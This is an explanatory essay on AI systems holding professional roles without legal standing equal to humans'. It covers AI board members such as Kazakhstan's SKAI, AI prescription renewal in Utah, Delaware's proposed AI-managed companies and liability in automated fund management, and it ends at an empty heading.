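# Giving AI systems professional authority without equal standing: company boards, money management and medical care

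## What it means to hold a role without equal standing

AI systems now take part in decisions that companies, investment firms and clinics used to leave to human professionals. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a seat and a vote on its board in 2025. Utah lets AI systems renew certain prescriptions and, in one case, write them. None of these systems can lose a licence, pay damages or claim the treatment that a human in the same post could. Lawyers, regulators and professional bodies disagree about how much such systems should decide, and whether some posts should stay with humans however good the software becomes.

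An imaginary AI system with three posts illustrates most of the difficulty. It holds the ninth seat on a manufacturing company's board, which votes this afternoon on a merger with a rival. It manages the portfolio of a pension fund for retired teachers, trading all day. In the evening it handles a 71-year-old woman's request for another three months of her blood thinner. The merger may ruin the company, and the portfolio may lose a third of its value. The woman may have developed a stomach ulcer since she last saw a doctor, in which case the drug could make her bleed internally.

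The combination is invented, but the prescription is realistic. Doctronic, an AI system used in Utah, has blood thinners among the 190 medicines on its renewal list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The family doctor who heads the state's medical licensing board singled out blood thinners as dangerous for patients who develop ulcers.

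### Role and authority

A role is a professional position with recognised powers and duties, such as director, portfolio manager or physician. Authority is the power to make decisions that bind other people or directly affect them. Roles and authority do not always go together. For example, software can have authority over a prescription without being appointed to any role, and an honorary chairman has hardly any authority.

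Authority comes in degrees, and engineers have graded the autonomy of machines in a similar way for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade AI agents by what is left for the user to do: operate the agent, collaborate with it, act as its consultant, approve its riskier steps, or only observe. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy.

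Professional roles need a slightly different scale, because autonomy concerns the agent and its user, while authority concerns everyone a decision affects. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that only runs calculations in the background, unsupervised, all day. It has a lot of autonomy but almost no authority. Five levels of authority are enough to describe these roles.

| Level of authority | Company board | Money management | Medical care |
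|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares material | Summarises board papers and tidies the minutes | Compiles prices and drafts the report to clients | Takes a patient's history before the appointment |
| Advises | Argues against a proposed acquisition | Recommends selling a bond | Suggests a diagnosis from a scan |
| Decides subject to prior approval | Picks a supplier; a director must sign before the contract binds | Selects trades; a manager must release them | Renews a prescription; a physician must authorise it before it reaches the pharmacy |
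| Decides subject to later review | Approves routine spending; the audit committee reads the list each quarter | Trades within set limits; a risk committee checks the record each week | Sends an acne prescription to the pharmacy; a physician reviews it afterwards |
| Decides alone | Moves cash between subsidiaries, and nobody reviews the transfers | Shifts savings between funds, and nobody reviews the choice | Prescribes an acne cream, and nobody reviews that prescription |

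The board examples of preparing and advising come from Birchall. The other board entries and the whole money-management column are illustrations. The three medical decisions come from Utah. Doctronic's first phase requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nolla Health's acne system is due to move up the scale. Under the plan described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), physicians first review every prescription beforehand, then every prescription afterwards, and finally a sample of at least 10 per cent. At that last stage, as many as nine patients in ten may get a cream that no doctor has considered for them, before or after. The system decides alone for those patients, although somebody still audits the programme.

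A board vote is hard to place on the scale. Nobody approves or reverses the three-post system's vote on the merger, so it casts that vote alone, but the decision belongs to all nine members. Its vote settles the matter if the eight humans split evenly and has no effect if they vote seven to one. The other two posts are easier to place. The pension portfolio falls under later review if the trustees read a monthly report, and the blood thinner falls under prior approval as long as a physician must authorise it. The same software therefore holds three different amounts of authority on the same day because the people around it have arranged each post differently.

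### Persons, principals and fiduciary duty

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), most legal systems recognise just two kinds: natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are non-human entities such as companies.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, in *AI and the Law* (2025), treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations whose contents can vary, and notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have some form of it. Whether something is a legal person does not settle whether it has a mind. AI systems currently have no legal personhood.

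A principal is the person or body for whom a role-holder acts. In the three-post system, the principals are the manufacturing company, the pension fund and the patient. Writers on AI agents often use the same word for the person or firm that deploys the agent and controls it. Under the proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for example, software that has become detached from its principal loses its authority once its credentials expire. The principals in these two senses can have different interests. The patient wants the right drug, while the firm that runs the software may want as few cases as possible to reach its salaried doctors. Utah appears to have anticipated this conflict. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a human. From here on, "principal" means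 only the company, client or patient whom a professional serves.

Fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act with loyalty and care for a principal who depends on one's judgement. Loyalty means that a director who secretly owns shares in a rival may not steer a merger vote involving it. Care means reading the board papers before voting. English law also requires directors to exercise independent judgement. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* explains that they may give weight to an expert's view or an AI tool's output, but must assess it critically and supervise whatever they delegate. Bana and Julka (2026) conclude in *The rise of AI board members* that directors can hand tasks over to AI but still hold the duties themselves. Courts in different countries disagree about whether a doctor is strictly a fiduciary, but a doctor's duties of care and confidentiality impose many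 of the same obligations.

### The four parts of standing

Standing is the legal position that goes with a role, and it has four parts. Eligibility is whether someone may hold the role. Duties are what the holder owes, and to whom. Liability is what can happen to the holder after a breach, such as damages, a fine, removal or the loss of a licence. Protections are the defences and claims that the holder can raise. A role-holder has equal standing if all four match those of a human in the same role.

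| | Human director | Company | Trainee doctor | Present AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | May hold office once appointed | May not be a director in most countries | May practise under supervision | May not be a director in most countries; holds no medical licence |
| Duties | Loyalty, care and independent judgement, owed to the company | Whatever statute and its own contracts impose | Care towards patients | None |
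| Liability | Can owe damages and lose the seat | Pays from its own assets | Can face a patient's lawsuit and lose the right to practise | None of its own |
| Protections | A defence for good-faith reliance on proper reports | Owns property and sues in its own name | Employment rights and a hearing before a regulator | None of its own |

People tend to forget that a director's office brings legal protection as well as liability. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and suitable reports, if they meet the statute's conditions, as the National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* notes. A director who relied on a careful valuation when voting for a merger that later failed can offer that reliance as a defence in court.

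Unequal standing is common. A trainee has less eligibility than a senior colleague, yet owes patients care and can lose a career over a mistake. A company has duties and ample money, and nobody thinks it is wronged because it cannot marry. AI differs in kind because, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), current law treats it as property, with no rights, duties or direct liability. It falls short on all four rows of the table, not just part of one as the trainee does.

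Legislators could fill some of those cells and leave the rest empty. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for doing this deliberately, by giving each type of entity its own set of obligations, as the law already does for companies. The practical difficulty is identifying what owes the obligation. A company has a registration, a headquarters and an agent who accepts legal papers. If the woman with the ulcer wanted to sue the three-post system itself, she would have to choose between the underlying model, the copy that handled her request, and the whole arrangement that also voted on the merger. The Law Commission expects that AI systems with legal personality would need some means of identification, much as people have names and national insurance numbers.

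### Two complaints in one phrase

People who object that an AI system holds a role "without equal standing" may mean that it has power without liability. A teacher whose pension has shrunk wants someone to answer for it, but the AI system that chose the investments has no money to compensate the teacher and no career to lose.

The teacher still has a remedy. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology, concluded that existing law can deal with most harm from AI, as reported in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce reasoned that AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies involved. Utah's prescribing pilots similarly put a licensed physician's name on every prescription and require the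 company to carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. Somebody usually pays, so the remaining complaint is that the party held responsible did not make the decision and may have had little real part in it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no one could fairly be held responsible.

The same phrase can also mean that the system carries burdens without rights. The complaint is that the software does a professional's work but cannot resign, and its owner can delete it. *Operational Agency* compares the legal position of AI with that of slaves under Roman law, who could plainly act but lacked legal personhood. The comparison shows that a legal system can rely for centuries on the skilled work of those to whom it denies rights. It does not show that software is wronged, as slaves were, since that depends on whether software has interests that anyone could harm. The complaint also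 has little basis in law at present, because software has no legal duties and therefore no legal burdens.

That could change, most likely through an attempt to fix the problem of power without liability. Suppose a legislature made the three-post system liable and gave it a fund from which victims could claim, but changed nothing else. The system would then owe duties and face penalties while owning nothing for its own purposes and having no say in its work. The Law Commission lists filling liability gaps as one reason for giving AI legal personality. As a reason against, it warns that developers could use such systems as "liability shields", so the reform might fail the teacher as well.

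### Why this is not only a question of ability

All this is harder to dismiss because the systems are not plainly incompetent. According to Birchall, boards mostly use them to summarise papers and tidy minutes, but Lloyds Banking Group uses an AI agent for analysis before high-level meetings, and some boards have reportedly turned to AI to break a deadlock. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) praises an article by Zhaoyi Li which suggests that an AI agent could serve effectively in a director-like role. Bana and Julka recount that Vital, a system which a Hong Kong venture capital fund appointed in 2014, helped the fund avoid collapse and earned a vote on its investments, though one fund's survival is weak evidence of the system's skill.

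In its first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewing the prescription in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In six or seven of every hundred requests, the software would have renewed the prescription and the physician would not. The sample was small, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and a doctor who sees the software's answer first may be influenced by it, so agreement does not prove the software was right. The state's office reported in an early update that none of the disagreements carried more than "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the company's own analysis, and that outside testers had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit. Doctronic's record on diagnosis is poorer. It matched human doctors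 in 80 per cent of 500 consultations, according to a paper that the company's own scientists wrote and nobody independently reviewed.

Results like these are relevant to how much authority a system should have. Utah, for example, requires Nolla Health's software to agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time, and to miss no case that called for immediate referral to a doctor, before it moves up a level. Even if it agreed with them 100 per cent of the time, the software would still have no assets, no licence and no duty to the woman who takes the blood thinner. A trainee in a first hospital post would have all of that standing, despite perhaps making more mistakes than the software. Joanne McEnteggart, an executive at a firm that administers board meetings, raised two objections to bots as directors that apply however well a bot reads a balance sheet. She told Birchall that a bot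 "cannot be held personally responsible in law" and that nobody can vouch for its fitness to sit on a board.

An AI system's abilities matter when defining its professional duties. Courts judge a professional's care against that of a reasonable professional in the same circumstances. The Law Commission doubts that this comparison suits a system whose skills are above a human's in some areas and below in others. A medical AI system might catch a drug interaction that most doctors would miss, but fail to ask a patient about stomach pain that any of them would have noticed.

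## Who may sit on a company board

Company law limits who may be a director, regardless of ability. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 is less strict, requiring each company to have at least one director who is an individual, as Bana and Julka explain. Other companies may fill the remaining seats. Parliament voted in 2015 to end most of these corporate directorships, but a decade later ministers had still not brought the ban into force.

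Delaware law would keep the imaginary system with three posts out of the ninth seat on the manufacturing company's board because it is not human. In Britain, the eight human directors already satisfy the minimum number of human directors, but the system still could not take the seat because it is not a legal person of any kind. A company could take the seat there, even one that did whatever the system recommended.

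One reason to require human directors is that courts need someone to punish. A judge can order a human director to pay damages, ban her from running companies or, for fraud, send her to prison. If a court punishes a corporate director, its owners can wind it up and start another. One human on the board is enough for this purpose, and British law requires only one. Delaware's rule that every director must be human makes more sense if the aim is to have human judgement behind every vote.

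### What a board may hand over

Requiring directors to be human would achieve little if they could sign a contract passing every decision to software. Boards routinely leave purchasing to managers, send audit questions to a committee and hire banks to value takeover targets. But according to Bana and Julka, most legal systems stop a board from transferring its core authority to run the company, which confines AI to advising, forecasting and observing. In Kazakhstan, an individual director also may not delegate her functions to anyone else, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, so she cannot send a lawyer or an AI system to vote on a merger in her place.

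The manufacturing company's board could therefore ask an AI system how much it would save by closing a duplicate factory after the merger. A standing rule to buy any rival that the system scores above 80 would be much harder to defend, because the directors would no longer be deciding on each purchase.

Relying on advice is easier to justify than delegating a decision, but the legal protection has a gap when the adviser is a machine. Delaware's defence of good-faith reliance covers an outside expert if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care, and the statute refers to a person. A director who relied on a chatbot's analysis of a merger therefore seems to have a weaker defence than one who relied on a bank's valuation, even if the bank's analysts used the same chatbot. The distinction makes sense when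 the valuation turns out to be wrong, because the bank put its name to the report and has a reputation to protect, while the chatbot's supplier will usually have disclaimed responsibility for its answers.

Some legal scholars would treat AI output like a human expert's advice. Bana and Julka partly agree. They think directors may use a system even if nobody can fully explain it and it is not itself liable for anything. But they say directors must take care over how the company selects, trains, tests and deploys the system, and that blindly accepting a recommendation will not protect them from a negligence claim.

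### Kazakhstan's digital director

The best-documented attempt to make software a director comes from Kazakhstan. Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, is wholly owned by the government and holds companies in oil, gas, mining, transport and telecommunications. A system called Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence (SKAI) joined its board on 26 September 2025, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund presented SKAI to the president at a technology forum in October. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes it as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund hoped it would make governance more transparent and decisions better informed.

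BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* reports that Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, told a government briefing in January 2026 that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings with three to seven items each. SKAI gave an opinion on every item and based its vote on that opinion. Like the other members, it voted in favour of nearly every item.

That makes between 18 and 42 votes, which prove very little. If everyone else also voted in favour, SKAI's vote changed nothing, and a system that approved everything would have produced almost the same record. The few items on which SKAI did not vote in favour would be far more informative, but Ospanov's reported remarks do not describe them. A system that works from 17 years of a board's decisions may also tend to repeat that board's habits. To show whether SKAI improved anything, the fund would have to publish SKAI's opinions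 and identify where one changed a human director's position.

Its independence is also doubtful. Ospanov said the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model, and the supercomputer it runs on belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The prime minister chairs the fund's board. A human candidate with similar ties to a ministry and a portfolio company would struggle to qualify as an independent director of a government fund.

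QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked the country's financial regulator about the appointment and published the reply, which TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports. The regulator said that Article 54 of the law on joint stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director, and that the rule applies to every such company, including those with state owners. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility. These requirements reflect the two usual reasons for wanting humans, their judgement and their exposure to sanctions.

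The fund's defence rested on Article 8 of the special law that governs it, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. The Mondaq analysis finds this unconvincing because Article 8 specifies who elects the directors but sets no separate test for who may be one, and Kazakhstan's general company law still applies wherever the special law does not provide otherwise. If the fund were right, the government could presumably also elect another company to the board, which the general company law does not permit.

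SKAI's presence also complicates the board's procedures. Directors of the fund often vote by sending in ballots instead of meeting. The fund held 21 board meetings in 2025, only five of them in person, according to its annual report. SKAI took part in six, so it must have voted by ballot at least once. The Mondaq analysis raises the question of who would sign such a ballot. If a staff member signs for SKAI, that may amount to the delegation that Kazakh law forbids. If nobody can sign, it is unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid.

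These defects have had little visible effect so far, perhaps partly because the law limits who can challenge a board decision. A director who missed the meeting or voted against an irregular decision can sue over it, and a shareholder can sue if the decision harmed the company or the shareholder's own interests. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Outside investors have more reason to worry, because the board sets the terms of large bond issues and approves major acquisitions. The Mondaq analysis advises them to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

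#### What kind of vote, and for how long

Official descriptions of SKAI's position differ. In 2025, the fund and the prime minister's office said it had voting rights, and Birchall reports that the chief executive said it voted on every item at its first meeting. A June 2026 draft document for the Hong Kong share listing of Kazakhstan's national railway, which the fund owns, describes SKAI's position more cautiously. Its chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* lists SKAI separately from the four independent directors, as "an additional member on a pilot basis", and does not mention a vote.

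The wording may only reflect lawyers' caution in documents for investors, or it could mean that the government no longer regards SKAI as a full director. However, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a May notice from the Kazakh stock exchange, put the board at "eight people", a total that is correct only if it includes SKAI. At most, the evidence supports the claim that SKAI cast votes which the fund treated as real and the regulator considered unlawful. Calling the appointment a pilot does not remove the regulator's objection, because the regulator reads the natural-person rule as having no exception for trials.

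SKAI was still listed on the fund's *Board of Directors* web page in late August 2026. The fund's management has since changed, and SKAI may have kept its seat or lost it without an announcement. Officers of the national security committee detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on 11 November on suspicion of corruption, as Interfax's *В Астане задержаны главы госфонда "Самрук-Казына" и КТЖ* (2026) reports. He had publicly championed SKAI, but the suspicions against him and other managers are not evidence about the system. The government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek to replace him on 1 December. Neither Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) nor Kazpravda's *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), an account of a board meeting in early November, mentions SKAI.

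### Observers, advisers and a veto

Companies can avoid most of these legal difficulties by making an AI system a non-voting board observer. International Holding Company, the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, did this in February 2024 with a system named Aiden Insight. *UAE’s biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* (Elbahrawy, 2024) reports that the system's work includes assessing risks and monitoring compliance. It can also follow a discussion as it happens and offer data or recommendations. An observer holds no office, so the natural-person rule does not apply to it.

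A company still has to ask whose interests such an adviser serves. G42, an Emirati technology company, and Microsoft backed Aiden Insight, and Elbahrawy notes that G42 and International Holding Company are both part of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan's business empire. If the board were considering a contract with G42, a human observer from a sister company could leave the room during the discussion, but advice from G42's software would be awkward even if the software had no vote.

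Lloyds Banking Group gives its AI agent less authority. The agent reportedly analyses material before meetings and helps directors and executives plan agendas and counter human bias. Bana and Julka describe the project as a pilot. On the scale of five levels of authority, the agent prepares material and advises, and the directors make all the decisions.

Sources disagree about whether VITAL, the system at the Hong Kong fund Deep Knowledge Ventures, had a vote on the board. Bana and Julka say it did. Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, describes it as a non-voting member, because Hong Kong company law did not allow it to be a full one. She quotes the managing director, who explained that the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision "without corroboration by Vital". Kole's account is more convincing because it gives the actual arrangement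 and shows how others could have come to call it a vote, so VITAL was probably never a voting director in law.

That promise gave VITAL more power than a vote would have. Five directors can outvote a sixth, but these five had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL did not support, so the system could block a purchase but not force one through. The arrangement also exposes a weakness in eligibility rules, which control who holds the title of director but do not stop directors from binding themselves to somebody else's opinion. The limits on delegation have to prevent that, and a court might well have asked whether the five directors were still exercising their own judgement.

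Birchall reports that in a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49 per cent of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should keep. That figure counts reviews still in progress, which can last for years. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it has an interest in presenting the subject as urgent, but its chief executive, Pippa Begg, told Birchall that giving AI a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

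### An AI board against six human ones

Supporters of AI directors can point to an experiment by researchers at INSEAD, the business school in France, and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania (Stern, 2026, *Aye, robot*). Six boards of human executives and one of AI chatbots received the same agenda and discussed the same business problem in a two-hour meeting, and the researchers kept a transcript. The human boards then assessed themselves, and independent human experts and AI assessors judged all seven.

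The assessors judged the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, how easily the company could carry out the decision, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost everything. The human boards kept revisiting their options without settling on a strategy, seldom set concrete targets and engaged little with the papers they had received in advance. The AI board cited figures from those papers, reconciled discrepancies between them and set out next steps for its decisions. It did worse on the informal and interpersonal side of the work.

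The finding about preparation is easy to believe, because directors are busy, board papers are long, and software will read all of them. The claim that the AI board made better decisions is much less certain, because nobody carried out any of the decisions. "Decision quality" here means how good a decision looked to an assessor, and language models are very good at making decisions look clear and well supported. AI assessors may also favor that style, although human experts made similar criticisms of the human boards. The comparison included only one AI board, so it cannot show how much the board's performance would vary between meetings.

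A simulated case leaves out much of what makes a director useful. The participants all had the same papers, and nobody had a motive to mislead them. Real boards often fail because managers have kept something out of the papers, and a good director notices, for example, when the finance chief becomes evasive about one factory. No one in the experiment had money, a reputation or a friendship at stake either. Some of the hesitation that counted against the humans might be sensible in a director whom shareholders can sue for approving a ruinous merger. The experiment therefore tests part of the duty of care and very little of the duty of loyalty.

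The two lead researchers draw modest conclusions. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD told Stern that AI could summarise papers, work out alternative scenarios, coach the discussion or, most ambitiously, take part almost as a member. Valery Yakubovich of Wharton does not foresee a time when people can be sure that AI will act without major or obvious mistakes, and he wants humans in a position to catch them.

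Bana and Julka describe a study with broadly similar findings, in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian firm. The AI helped most by interrupting fixed patterns of thought and slowing the executives down enough to reflect, which depended on people being willing to question its output. Humans were marked down for indecision in the experiment with simulated boards, but at Giesswein it helped when the AI delayed a decision.

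### Li's case for artificial fiduciaries

Zhaoyi Li's 2024 law review article *Artificial Fiduciaries*, which Heminway summarises and reviews, makes the most developed argument for letting AI systems become directors. The argument can be set out as five premises.

1. Boards made up only of humans have lasting faults. Executives pursue their own interests at the company's expense, "independent" directors may not be independent, and the quality of boards varies widely.
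2. A company could train an AI system on past board decisions until it could do the work of an independent director.
3. AI directors would remain a minority and contribute through fixed procedures, with a status somewhere between a human fiduciary and a tool.
4. The duties of care and loyalty can apply to such a system if lawyers translate them into demands on its data, its builders and its output.
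5. Legislatures can change the law to fit. They would drop the natural-person rule, require a certain number of human directors, set terms and voting rights for the AI ones, and let shareholders sue them.

Few people who have served on a board would dispute the first premise. The INSEAD and Wharton experiment gives the second some support, subject to the reservations about that experiment. The third leaves open why the system should have a vote, since an observer can read the same papers and make the same objections. On a board of nine, the extra vote matters only when the humans split evenly or nearly evenly, which is when shareholders would most want to know who decided and why. To justify the proposal, Li needs some reason to think that human directors would ignore good advice unless the adviser could also vote.

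Human directors may be more likely to follow an AI system too readily. Li lists this among the objections to her own proposal, and Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, warned Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink. Limiting the number of AI seats doesn't prevent this, because a system with one seat still gets a majority if five of the eight human directors routinely vote as it recommends.

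The duty of care is the easier of the two to apply to an AI system. A court could examine which data went into the system, who chose it and how the company tested the result. What should count as a breach is less clear. Li holds that output below established standards of conduct would violate the duty. But under what American lawyers call the business judgement rule, courts generally leave human directors' decisions alone if the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts, even when the decisions turned out badly. Judging an AI director by its output could therefore hold it to a harsher standard than human directors. If courts looked instead at how the system was prepared, the duty would in effect fall on the people who built, chose and supervised it.

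Loyalty is a harder problem. An AI director has no bonus to protect and no relatives who want contracts, which is a large part of its appeal, but its supplier has customers, investors and products to sell. Li wants the coders and the people who hire them to be impartial, the data to come from varied sources, and confidential information to be protected. But suppose the manufacturing company and the rival it hopes to buy both rent a director from the same supplier. A human could not loyally advise both sides on the price. Two separate copies of the software might keep each side's secrets and still both tend to overvalue factories, and neither board would be likely to notice. The problem already arises in practice, since SKAI and Aiden Insight each came from an organisation with close ties to the company it was supposed to help.

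Li would address liability by letting shareholders sue the artificial fiduciary. That right is worth little if the AI owns nothing. Someone would have to give the AI director capital or buy insurance for it, and the amount would determine how much protection shareholders had. An AI director is easy to remove, but removal does not hurt it, so the threat of removal cannot deter carelessness as the threat of a ruined career can with a human director. The supplier would have to be the one deterred, by the risk of losing the contract.

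Despite her praise, Heminway is not persuaded to hire an AI colleague for the boards she serves on. But she asks how different Li's proposal is from what directors already do when they consult public AI tools not designed for boardrooms. This comparison may be the best argument for the proposal. A director who privately asks a chatbot how to vote, and follows its advice, is letting it decide a board vote without telling anyone. With a formal AI director, the other members would at least know it was there, and the company could test it beforehand.

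### Companies with no humans inside

Li would change the rule that directors must be human. It may also be possible to avoid the rule where companies can serve as directors. A corporate director normally acts through its staff, but software could run it instead. The corporate director would have the legal personality that the software lacks.

American lawyers have discussed companies run by software for more than a decade. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, described how a founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a piece of software, and then leave it with no members. Many statutes, however, dissolve a company that has no members for long. John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that several states had no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by software. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall this claim in an article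 announcing a plan to create such companies deliberately. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Norm Ai, which encodes law into AI systems, is the state's partner in the project.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC, which could own property, sue and be sued in its own name. The bill would block Bayern's route. Every AIC would need exactly one member, roughly its owner, and would dissolve if it had none. The member could be a human or an ordinary Delaware company, but not another AIC, so two AICs could not own each other. Each AIC would also have to name a human representative whom people can contact.

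The bill assigns duties and liability in some unusual ways:

- The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. The AI manager must follow the operating agreement and the act, and must record what it does.
- Courts would presume that the AI agent knows whatever it stores or can derive, and that it intends the consequences an ordinarily prudent human would foresee.
- The member must provide enough capital for the AIC's business and keep its assets above its debts by a margin that the Secretary of State sets. Creditors could enforce this obligation.
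- A member who has done so does not pay for the AIC's acts merely because the AIC was its instrument. The protection ends if the member used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or knowingly or carelessly let it stray outside its stated purpose.

The presumptions about knowledge and intent neatly avoid the old problem of deciding whether software can really know that a statement was false. A court would instead ask what information the system held and what a sensible human would have expected to happen.

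The dispute over the bill is mostly about the member's protection. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue in Fortune that giving AI a legal form creates a definite entity to hold responsible and seek damages from. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried that it would outsource liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objected that the state has no overall plan for handling harm such companies might do. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that in October 2026 James Comer, the committee's Republican chair, demanded documents from Delaware and expressed concern that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) notes that the bill awaits the legislature's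 return in January 2027. The bill would at first admit AICs only to a supervised trial.

Suppose the bill passes and an AIC seeks the ninth seat on the manufacturing company's board. An ordinary Delaware corporation still could not elect it, because the bill does not change the natural-person rule, which is in a different part of the state's code. A British company might be able to, if it kept one human director and the 2015 ban remained out of force. According to the Mondaq analysis, the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone in Kazakhstan with its own company law, recognises legal entities as directors. A company built around SKAI might therefore qualify there, although SKAI itself does not qualify in the rest of Kazakhstan.

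The AIC would partly satisfy the demand for someone to hold liable, because it would have a name, an address for legal papers and some money. But if the merger lost £200 million and the AIC held £1 million, the manufacturing company could recover very little from it, and the member would usually keep the rest of its wealth. Human directors seldom pay such sums themselves either, since insurers normally do, but a court can ban them from ever running a company again. If a court dissolved the AIC, the member could load the same software into a new one the following week.

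The AIC would not satisfy anyone who wants human judgement behind each vote. Registration changes who holds the software's contracts and debts, but the same system still reads the papers and reaches the same conclusion about the merger. Li's article builds on a 2014 proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson to let companies hire a firm to provide board services. That proposal helps little here because the firms they had in mind employed people, so a client could expect that some human had thought about the merger, even if it did not know which one.

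Britain's minimum of one human director would also offer less protection than it seems to, because a board with one human and eight AICs could satisfy it. The human would give courts someone to punish, but would lose any vote on which the AICs agreed.

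## Managing other people's money

Delaware bars companies from sitting on boards, but a company may manage a pension fund almost anywhere. The retired teachers whose savings are invested by the hypothetical AI system that holds three posts have probably never met the person in charge of their money. Their trustees signed a contract with a firm, and the firm decides which employees and programs do the work.

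That contract is usually a discretionary mandate, which lets the manager buy and sell without asking the client first. It sets out the portfolio's purpose, what it may hold, how much risk the manager may take and how often the manager must report. The teachers' trustees might allow shares and government bonds, forbid borrowing and cap any one company at 2 per cent of the fund. The trustees already don't approve individual trades, so they lose little control when a program chooses the trades instead of an employee. A company director has no equivalent contract to give a program, because the law expects her to use her own judgement when she votes.

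Finance also had practical reasons to let software trade. A manager who sells a million shares at once will push the price down, so programs have long split big orders into hundreds of small ones and spread them over the day. These programs can also go wrong faster than anyone can react. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. Although the program had made the trades, the US Securities and Exchange Commission later based its case entirely on what the firm had failed to do, and fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls on its orders.

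### The firm and the named manager

American law requires most firms that sell investment advice to register under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and these firms owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff treated automated advisers, which put savers into portfolios after an online questionnaire, like any other advisers rather than as a new legal category.

Wealthfront, one of the largest robo-advisers, had told clients that it would monitor their accounts for wash sales, in which an investor sells something at a loss and buys it back too soon to claim the tax benefit. It did not, and a year later the SEC found wash sales in at least 31 per cent of the accounts enrolled in its tax strategy. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. A human adviser who broke the same promise would have committed the same breach.

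British law also gives the permission to the firm, but it makes a named person responsible for the work. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm must record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her, provided they show she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier behind its disastrous 2018 computer migration. A senior manager who buys a trading agent would therefore struggle to argue that only the agent's builder was at fault. It is less clear what steps would be reasonable for a system whose choices nobody can fully explain.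 The manager could test, limit and monitor the agent and still be unable to tell a tribunal why it made a particular sale of the teachers' bonds.

### What regulators ask of AI agents

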